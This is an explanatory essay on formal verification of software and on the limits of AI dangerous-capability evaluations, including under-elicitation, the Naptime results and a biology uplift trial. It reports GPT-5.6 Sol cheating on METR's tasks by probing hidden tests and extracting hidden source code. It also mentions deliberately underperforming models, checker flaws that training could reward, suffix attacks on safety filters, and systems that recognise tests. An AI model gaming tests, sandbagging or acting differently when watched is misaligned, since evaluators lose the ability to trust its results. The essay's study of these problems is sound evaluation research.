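Verifying the function requires a specification, a model, a proof and a checker. The *specification* is the requirement that, for all values of n, s and k, the function reads only positions 0 to n − 1. The *model* is a mathematical description of how the program behaves. In this model, numbers run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1, and a sum too large for 64 bits starts again from 0.

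The *proof* is short. If the function refuses, or if k is 0, it reads nothing. Otherwise s ≤ n, so n − s is not negative and can't wrap. The first position it reads is s, which is at least 0. The last is

s + k − 1 ≤ s + (n − s) − 1 = n − 1

so every position lies inside the message. The *checker* is a program that confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. A person or an AI system can find the proof by any method, including luck, because the checker examines only the result.

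These few lines cover all 2¹⁹² combinations of three 64-bit numbers, about 6 × 10⁵⁷ cases. If the programmer had instead written the more natural check s + k ≤ n, it would be just as safe with ordinary whole numbers, but on a real machine the sum can wrap around. For example, s = 2⁶⁴ − 8 and k = 16 add up to 8, so the request passes the check for a 100-byte message and the function reads far outside it. A proof based on a model without wrapping would still be valid for that model, even though the real program is unsafe. Random testing would be slow to reveal the mistake, because for a 100-byte message only about one random pair in 2 × 10¹⁷ wraps and passes the check. At a billion tests a second, finding one would take nearly six years on average.

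The specification can also be too weak. A function that refuses every request satisfies this one, and so does a function that sends the right bytes to the wrong client.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The limits on static analysers come from a result that Henry Rice published in 1953. He considered properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

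The proof builds on the halting problem. If a tool could always tell whether a program eventually stops, someone could write a program that runs the tool on its own code and does the opposite of the answer. The tool would be wrong about that program, so no such tool can exist. The same limit applies to memory flaws. For any program, someone could write a second program that runs the first inside a safe simulator and then writes outside an array. The second program has a memory flaw exactly when the first one stops, so a tool that could always tell whether a program has a memory flaw would also solve the halting problem.

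The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, as with the bounds check above. Programmers can also write a program in a way that makes it easier to prove things about, or use a restricted language in which an algorithm can always answer the question.

### Are undiscovered vulnerabilities unlimited?

Spring uses Rice's theorem in his argument that undiscovered vulnerabilities are effectively unlimited, but the theorem doesn't support that conclusion. He mistakenly treats "undecidable" as meaning "uncountable". The set of all programs that stop is undecidable but countable, because the set of all programs is countable.

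Given unlimited time, a tester could list every input that triggers a flaw that shows up in a finite run, such as a write outside an array. The tester would run the program on the first input for one step, on the first two inputs for two steps, and so on, recording each violation. Every triggering input would eventually appear, but no general method could determine when the list was complete. Undecidability also doesn't determine how many flaws a given program contains. The bounds-checked function, for example, has none of the stated kind.

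Spring's second argument concerns real computers, whose memory is finite. A program that can use 3.5 gigabytes has about 10^8,400,000,000 possible memory states. Spring calculates that even if verification could reduce each kilobyte to a single statement, about 10^1,000,000 interactions between statements would remain, far too many to search. But the number of states limits only methods that check them one by one. In Spring's own example of a loop over a one-kilobyte array, a suitable statement of a few dozen characters covers 2⁸¹⁹² states.

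Spring's more practical points are more convincing. He accepts that verification can establish specific properties of specific programs, and points out that a correct implementation of a bad design is still vulnerable. Since security policies differ, no single proof can cover everything that someone might call a vulnerability. It is sensible to assume that a large, unverified system has more flaws, but the record of old flaws being discovered is better evidence for this than the theory of computation. Spring also recommends restricted languages for the parts of a program that read input, and cites a research project that used them in software for a working prototype helicopter.

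### The assumptions behind seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. Its proofs cover the kernel's C code and, on some processors, the machine code as well, so that users there don't have to trust the compiler. According to seL4's description of the proofs, they rule out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors, memory leaks and several other common mistakes. Not every property holds on every platform.

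The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | Extent |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors |
| The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct starting state | About 1,200 lines |
| The hardware works as modelled, and the kernel manages its caches correctly | All supported hardware |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave properly | Each such device's driver needs its own verification |
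| No secrets leak through channels missing from the model | The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing |

The last assumption matters because a program can sometimes learn a secret from how long an operation takes. seL4's developers know that their model leaves out these timing channels, so their proof that secrets don't leak applies only to the channels in the model. They also admit that the checker can't confirm they listed all the necessary conditions in one area, the kernel's own use of virtual memory, so readers have to trust that the list is complete.

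An auditor of seL4 can therefore concentrate on a short list of places where faults might remain, and few ordinary audits give the next auditor anything as useful.

### Testing a verified compiler

A comparison of C compilers provides good evidence that proofs remove flaws in practice. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the others was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, and each commercial compiler did both within a few hours.

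One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which the proof didn't cover. Two more came from the model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. In these two cases the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty code. Yang and colleagues found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's. CompCert's main developer then extended the verified part, and Csmith found no wrong-code errors in about six years of processor time on the development version. By the rule of three, that puts the rate of such errors below about one per two years of processor time, at least for programs like those Csmith generates.

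A compiler can also fail without producing wrong code. According to a comment under *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, Csmith later found cases where CompCert 2.0 and 2.1 stopped with an internal error. This is a nuisance to users, but much less dangerous than a program that silently does the wrong thing.

### Flaws at the edge of the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found across IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system runs on several computers that have to agree on shared data even if some fail.

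| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out one request twice |

Some of the bugs compounded each other. The copy of the prover distributed with IronFleet crashed because of incompatible libraries, and the build tool treated a crash as a success, so it would have accepted any program as verified. IronFleet's developers didn't regard the double execution as a bug, because they understood the promised guarantee differently, and a proof can't settle that kind of disagreement.

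Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no errors in the protocols that keep the computers in agreement, although they looked specifically for them. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems, but those systems were much larger and had far more users, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Finding no protocol bugs also doesn't prove that there were none, though the researchers found 16 bugs elsewhere, which suggests that they searched competently. Their explanation is that a verified component can fail in a way the proof rules out only if it contains a bug and the specification or checker has a matching error that hides it.

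The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi succeeded without contradicting an earlier security proof. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the attack in 2017 against WPA2, the standard that then protected most wireless networks. Researchers had proved that the exchange of messages at the start of a connection keeps the encryption key secret and confirms who is taking part. By replaying one of these messages, an attacker could make a device reinstall the same key, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat under one key. The attacker could then decrypt some traffic without learning the key. The proof didn't cover this step because it didn't model when a device installs its key.

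### Proofs written by AI

Proofs have taken too much work for most software. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 22 person-years. It also reports that CompCert's proofs took 6 person-years and run to 100,000 lines, eight times the length of the compiler. AI systems can now do much of this work. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents outperform systems designed specifically to search for proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the correctness proof for one stage of the CertiCoq compiler. Researchers guided it in ordinary language and reviewed its proofs, but wrote none of the formal proof themselves. The theorem covers only source programs that terminate.

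Agents still struggle with larger projects. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave them 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total, and asked them to write both the code and the proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The best agent completed 27 projects but proved none of the specifications for the hardest ones. Every agent failed to complete the same ten projects. Agents could also submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, and these proofs exposed errors that the human reviewers had missed.

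Writing the right specification may be harder than proving that code meets it. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) prepared formal specifications for 500 real software issues and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on those issues. About a quarter of the repairs that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input. Giving the agent a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%, but asking it to write its own brought no improvement.

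The usual problem was a specification that covered only part of the required behaviour. In one issue, a plotting library cut off the edge of a graph. The correct specification requires the frame to contain every point and to touch the outermost point on each side. Without the second requirement, an absurdly large frame would satisfy the specification. The paper reports that 56% of the agent's specifications passed an audit. It also reports failure rates of 51% for issues the agent resolved and 92% for those it didn't, which would imply a pass rate below half if they cover the same set of specifications. "About half" is probably the safest reading.

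These proofs also depend on testing. The verifiers can't handle a whole software project, so each proof covers a separate model of the repaired code. Ma and colleagues check the model by running an executable version of it alongside the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. If the inputs are independent and no disagreements turn up, then by the rule of three the model and the code could still disagree on up to about 1 in 33,000 inputs of that kind.

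kirancodes's blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a similar limit in lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. By itself, this theorem covers only files that lean-zip has compressed, but an attacker can send any file. In April 2026 a Claude agent ran about 106 million fuzzing tests on the program and found no memory flaw in the verified code. It did find a memory flaw in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on, and a way to crash lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs.

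The proof checker can also accept a false proof. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Lean and an independently written checker both accepted a false proof about a famous open problem in mathematics. A developer identified the flaw within three days, and a fix was available the next day. seL4's developers, who use a different prover, consider a checking error very unlikely and advise people to worry about the other assumptions first. That is good advice when whoever produces the proof is honest. But the false proof was written to exploit the flaw, and training an AI system to produce whatever the checker accepts could reward it for finding more such flaws.

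### Certified robustness

For neural networks, the best-developed proofs concern *certified robustness*: within a stated distance of a given input, no change to that input alters the output. Consider a toy classifier that multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and labels the picture "cat" if the total is positive. Suppose one picture scores 4, and the weights, ignoring minus signs, add up to 300. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 can change the score by at most

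300 × 0.01 = 3

The score stays above zero, so the label can't change.

A verifier for a neural network calculates similar limits layer by layer. The limits usually get looser with each layer, so the verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Exact methods avoid this problem, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, can handle networks with millions of parameters, according to its developers, but large language models have billions.

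Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reached larger networks by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and returning the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the label wins with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.64. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, they certified the correct label for 49% of test pictures against changes smaller than 0.5. That is about the size of changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range.

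The formula is exact, but p is estimated by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified distance is about 3.8σ. Using more copies would increase this distance only slowly.

Distance is a poor measure of change for text, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can change every word without changing the meaning. Researchers can still prove narrow statements about language models. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who tries to get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding up to a fixed number of word-pieces to the end. Their method deletes word-pieces from the end, one at a time, and runs the filter on each shortened version. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter detects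 that request, no permitted ending can hide it. The guarantee holds for a filter of any size, but it doesn't cover reworded requests or requests the filter would miss even without an added ending.

### No specification for "cannot help"

A proof that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon would need a precise definition of the outputs that count as help. The model's weights and arithmetic are known exactly, which makes it easier to describe than seL4's hardware. But whether a text helps depends on what the reader already knows, what equipment they have and what else they can find. A paragraph of ordinary microbiology could be useless to one reader and supply the missing step for another. An attacker could also divide a task among many conversations, each harmless on its own. Even for ordinary software repairs, where people agreed on what a correct repair was, SWE-Proof's agent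 got about half its specifications wrong.

Developers could replace the missing definition with a second model that labels outputs as harmful or harmless. They might then be able to prove, at least for a small model, that it never produces an output the second model would label as harmful. But the second model would label some harmful outputs as harmless, and developers would have to estimate how often by testing it.

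Some requirements on the software around a model are much easier to specify. For example, developers could try to prove that a test environment never connects to a network address outside an approved list. Like seL4's guarantees, such a proof would depend on assumptions about the hardware and any unverified code, but not on what the model inside can do.

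## Why a model that fails a capability test may still have the capability

Nobody can yet define "unable to help with an attack" precisely enough to prove that a model fits the description, so developers test for it instead. If the model fails the tests, they can argue that it poses no unacceptable risk because it is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches this *inability argument* as an illustration, without claiming that it would be sound. One reason to doubt such an argument is *under-elicitation*, where a model has an ability but the evaluators' prompts, tools, training or computing budget fail to bring it out.

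### From threat model to threshold

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets out the steps of an inability argument for cyberattacks. Evaluators start from threat models, choose *proxy tasks* (safer stand-ins for steps towards the harm), decide how to run the model on them, and connect the results to a claim about risk, which in practice requires a score and a threshold. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a clean result for a dangerous model.

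Suppose a developer worries that amateur criminals will use its model to break into company networks through software flaws. If nobody considers that criminals might also use it to trick employees out of their passwords, no task will test for that. Barnett and Thiergart expect such gaps to grow, because models learn from more varied data than any person does. For instance, a language model also trained on genetic data might spot a biological threat that human experts would miss.

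Even with the right threat model, the test tasks may not resemble the harm closely enough. A hacking puzzle may demand skills that a real break-in doesn't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want evaluators to show that results on a proxy task predict results on similar tasks before relying on the proxy. As an example of a minimum standard, they suggest that the proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on new tasks. This is a modest standard, since a proxy could meet it and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained.

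A model may fail a test because evaluators gave it too few attempts or no way to run the program it was attacking. An automatic marker can also reject a correct answer, or count a refusal as a failure when an attacker could talk the model out of refusing. Average scores can hide successes too, because a model that fully solves one task in twenty gets the same 5% as a model that half-solves two.

A test's threshold for concern may be little more than a guess. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, describes an OpenAI study of biological risk in which experts marked participants' written answers. The researchers treated a mark of at least 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern, but acknowledged that they had chosen this number fairly arbitrarily and that it depended heavily on who was marking.

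These errors multiply. If each of the five steps has a 90% chance of preserving the evidence of a real danger, and the chances are independent, the whole evaluation has a detection rate of

0.9⁵ = 59%

With no false alarms, a clean result would lower a 50% probability of danger only to 29%.

### From 5% to 100% on the same tasks

The best-known case of under-elicitation began with *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024), which tested whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs. One group of tests involved buffer overflows, in which a program copies an input into a space too small for it and the extra characters overwrite neighbouring data. The model had to write an input that replaced a particular number with a value in a given range. It earned half a point for changing the number at all and a full point for a value in the range. OpenAI's GPT-4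 Turbo averaged 0.05. From all their exploitation tests, Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models "aren't likely to disrupt" cyberattack and defence.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, ran the same tests under different conditions. In the original tests, the model was given a whole program and had to give a single answer, with no room for reasoning. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the system automatically checked whether the attempt had succeeded.

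| Model | Original prompt, one attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in the original report and 0.02 when Glazunov and Brand repeated the test. Its score then rose to 0.71 on a single attempt and 1.00 with ten attempts.

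Barnett and Thiergart describe this as a rise from 5% to 71% of vulnerabilities exploited, which is not quite right because the scores include half points. When Glazunov and Brand used the original prompt, the model earned only half points, so it fully exploited none of the flaws. The original test therefore looks worse than the 5% figure suggests. A score of 1.00, by contrast, cannot include half points.

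Repeating the original test would not have revealed the problem. Twenty attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 0.20, and Glazunov and Brand expected it to level off around 0.50.

Glazunov and Brand's original prompt did not mention that the program contained a vulnerability. When they added one sentence asking the model to find and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score after 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to really lack the ability, since it barely improved with Naptime, but they expected the added sentence to help that model too.

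In another group of tests, the model had to make a program crash. When Glazunov and Brand added a sanitizer, GPT-4 Turbo's score with the original prompt rose from 0.16 to 0.32, so the original crash detection had missed about half of the model's successes. Other scores were too high because some programs contained an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. Removing it cut GPT-4 Turbo's best Naptime score from 0.76 to 0.55. Before this fix, doubling the number of steps had raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score after 20 attempts from 0.60 to 0.76.

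Glazunov and Brand did not think their results made the models dangerous. They wrote that the tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers, since finding a flaw in a puzzle that always contains one is much easier than searching real software. So although the scores in CyberSecEval 2 were far too low, its practical conclusion was still reasonable in mid-2024, though it did not hold for long. Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that Google's team later used a system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unknown vulnerability in SQLite, a database program. That model had scored 0.01 on buffer overflows with the original prompt.

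### Runs, tools and training in 2025 and 2026

Barnett and Thiergart thought that elicitation might become easier as developers trained models for long, multi-step tasks. Several of the 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier suggest that the set-up still makes a large difference to test results.

Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD shows why the computing budget matters. If one run in a thousand finds a particular flaw, an evaluation with ten runs will miss it 99% of the time, and one with a thousand runs will still miss it 37% of the time.

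An agent's test results can depend on which tools it has. In AuditBench, one additional tool raised the auditing agent's success rate by more than half, but another cut it by more than a third. An evaluator who had tried only the second tool would have measured less than half the success rate the agent reached with the first. Better information can help too. In SWE-Proof, a correct formal specification cut the agent's failures by about two thirds.

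The evidence on training is weaker. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' exercise identified the second of two deliberately underperforming models only after they were allowed to train the models, but they also had extra time, so training may not fully explain their success.

Only Taylor and colleagues were studying capability evaluations directly, and evaluators can't use any of these gains to correct the score on another test. For example, an evaluator who knows how much one tool helped AuditBench's agent still doesn't know how much a different tool would add to a score on biology tasks.

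### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that it is not how long the model can keep running. A model might finish a task that takes a person 11 hours in minutes.

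GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task had ruled out. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal information about hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

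| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to nearly six years of full-time work.

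METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Cheating was hard to detect and score, and the highest estimate was far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. If a model solved three of those five without cheating, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 15% to 95%. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

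METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are relevant evidence, but a trend is closer to a prior than to a test result, and OpenAI had a stake in the scores. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

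### A trial with 153 novices

Testing a model on its own doesn't show what people can do with it. In 2024, Righetti proposed a randomised trial in which non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), with Righetti as a senior author, reports a similar trial.

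The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models reducing a novice's chance of success by about three quarters, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

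Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They chose the number of participants on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If the models doubled the odds, the trial would still have found no significant difference 64% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time if they had no effect. The likelihood ratio is

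0.64 ÷ 0.95 = 0.67

so the lack of a significant difference would lower a 50% belief in doubled odds only to 40%. For tripled odds the belief would fall to 22%.

In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. These results suggest that AI had some benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

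Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. When a study finds no significant difference, they call for an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold increase. The trial's interval excludes an increase that large but not a doubling, so it would support a claim that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to succeed, but not a claim that they gave no help.

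That narrower claim also depends on who was using the models. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, which would have to consider skilled and determined users as well as the average novice. They tested models on the market by August 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

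### Why no test sets an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no test can set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because evaluators can't tell whether they have got the best out of it. Their leading example is Naptime. They add that a model can learn from material it is given during a task, so one that failed a complete task in testing because it lacked a single component skill might later pick up that skill from a manual or example that a user supplies. A model could therefore look safe even if it only just failed every component.

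The UK's AI Security Institute has similarly said that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function" (quoted in Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025).

This seems right as a claim about everything a model might ever do, since nobody can test a model with tools that don't exist yet. But the decision to release a model often depends on a narrower question. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart themselves say evaluators need to consider only what people can get the model to do, not its full potential. They are more worried about a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered.

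*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists what an inability argument must establish. A red team must identify ways to cause harm and design proxy tasks that a model would need to be able to do to cause harm in those ways. The model must fail those tasks even after *fine-tuning*, which here means further training on examples of people doing the tasks. Developers must also show that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant ability and that the model won't gain it later through learning or modification. Finally, the red team must be about as good as the attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm.

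The disagreement is narrower when evaluators fine-tune the model. Clymer and colleagues think that if a model still fails after training on good examples, this is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the methods the examples show. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might work where people can supply examples, as they can for known kinds of software vulnerability. Their objection is strongest for abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write the examples.

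### Large safety margins

Evaluators can argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability without eliciting its full ability, provided the model falls far enough short of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 40 hours. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released in late 2025, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even at the top of that interval, better elicitation would have to extend the horizon nearly sevenfold to reach 40 hours. METR judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement on its predecessors.

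GPT-5.6 Sol has no margin left. The top of METR's interval is already 40 hours even if every detected instance of cheating counts as a failure, and it is 11,400 hours if those attempts are discarded. Raising the danger threshold wouldn't solve the problem unless METR also had enough long tasks to show that the model fell below it. Measuring a margin requires tests that the model mostly fails, and software tasks that the leading models mostly fail are becoming scarce.

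In late 2026, this defence still holds for small models and older ones whose scores are far below the danger level, provided evaluators gave them suitable tools. It doesn't hold for the leading models' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Claude Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs in Anthropic's own tests. METR still thought in June that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of fully automating AI research, but it could not tell from its time-horizon estimates by how much. Newer models will need their own assessments.

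### Evaluators with more access than attackers

Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluations could in principle assess the risk of misuse if evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Developers can help by giving evaluators access the public doesn't have, such as permission to fine-tune the model or a version without safety training. If evaluators with this access can't bring out a dangerous ability, attackers without it probably can't either.

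Some evaluators now have part of this access. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's raw written reasoning. METR does not list permission to train the model as part of its access, so the evaluation fell short of the fine-tuning standard that Clymer and colleagues describe.

This advantage disappears if attackers obtain the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or retrain the model. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could steal the weights of leading models. They add that a state with its own experts may have little use for a model less skilled than they are. This is less reassuring now that models can find flaws that people missed for decades, and Barnett and Thiergart had already warned that even a less skilled model could help automate attacks on a large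 scale.

After an evaluation ends, attackers and others can keep trying new prompts and tools for as long as the model is available. Naptime came only two months after CyberSecEval 2. A developer can respond to a newly discovered capability by testing the model again and restricting the service, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

For late 2026, then, the argument from better access applies when a model's weights are secure and the concern is criminals with modest resources. It gives little support to claims about models that anyone can download. It also doesn't cover well-funded states or harm that a model might cause on its own initiative.

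### Failing an easy test

Righetti observes that, for many dangerous-capability tests, a model that fails is probably safe, but one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can't answer basic biology questions is unlikely to be able to teach a novice to make a weapon, but even a model that knows a great deal of biology may be unable to do so.

Likelihood ratios make this clearer. The first two rows of this table are invented for illustration, and the rest follow from them:

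| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model fails | 2% | 40% |
| Chance that a harmless model fails | 60% | 98% |
| A 50% probability of danger after a failure | 3% | 29% |
| A 50% probability of danger after a success | 71% | 97% |

Failing the easy test is strong evidence of safety because a dangerous model would almost never fail it. Passing it is only weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models pass too. Passing the hard test is stronger evidence of danger, but failing it is much weaker evidence of safety. Righetti wants harder tests because he thinks decision-makers won't accept burdensome restrictions on the basis of easy ones.

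The argument from an easy test depends on the 2% figure, and Naptime shows how it can be wrong. Exploiting a flaw in a program of about a hundred lines is easy compared with attacking real software, yet GPT-4 Turbo failed almost completely until it could reason and use tools. The argument also works only if the attacker needs the model to do the easy task. A model that can't read photographs of laboratory equipment could still help someone who describes the equipment in words.

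Easy tests can also stop being useful very quickly. In August 2024, Righetti described a test by Future House, an AI research organisation, in which models had to find errors in laboratory instructions. The models did much worse than biologists with doctoral training, although he notes that the biologists could use tools and the models couldn't. The next month, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on this kind of task, close to the roughly 79% scored by experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. The earlier models' failure no longer gave any reassurance about the newest model.

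When a model solves every easy test, the right response depends on who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes policymakers will need proof of danger, with Miotti and Wasil, who would make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety". If developers have the burden, they lose one argument for releasing a model once it solves the easy tests, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

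In late 2026, failure on an easy test is still good evidence that a small or specialised model lacks a capability, as long as the model has had the tools and training that an attacker could give it. The leading general models rarely fail such tests. They already matched or outperformed experts on many biology benchmarks before Hong and colleagues' trial.

Around the start of 2025, Transformer quoted the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris as predicting that inability arguments "will fail over the next year". He was only slightly early about finding software vulnerabilities, since Anthropic published its Mythos Preview results in April 2026. METR was still making an inability argument for fully automated AI research that June. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that when a model has a dangerous ability, developers have to argue that it can't cause harm while they are watching it closely,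 and evaluators have to test the developers' countermeasures as well as the model.

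## When the tested system can recognise the test

Ordinary code runs the same way whether or not anyone is auditing it, but Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that checked for an emissions test. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in September 2015, the software recognised the test from the steering angle, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

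Repeating the laboratory test could not have exposed the cheating. A cheating car would pass as reliably as a compliant one, so anyone who initially saw a 50% chance that a car was cheating should still have seen a 50% chance after it passed a thousand times.

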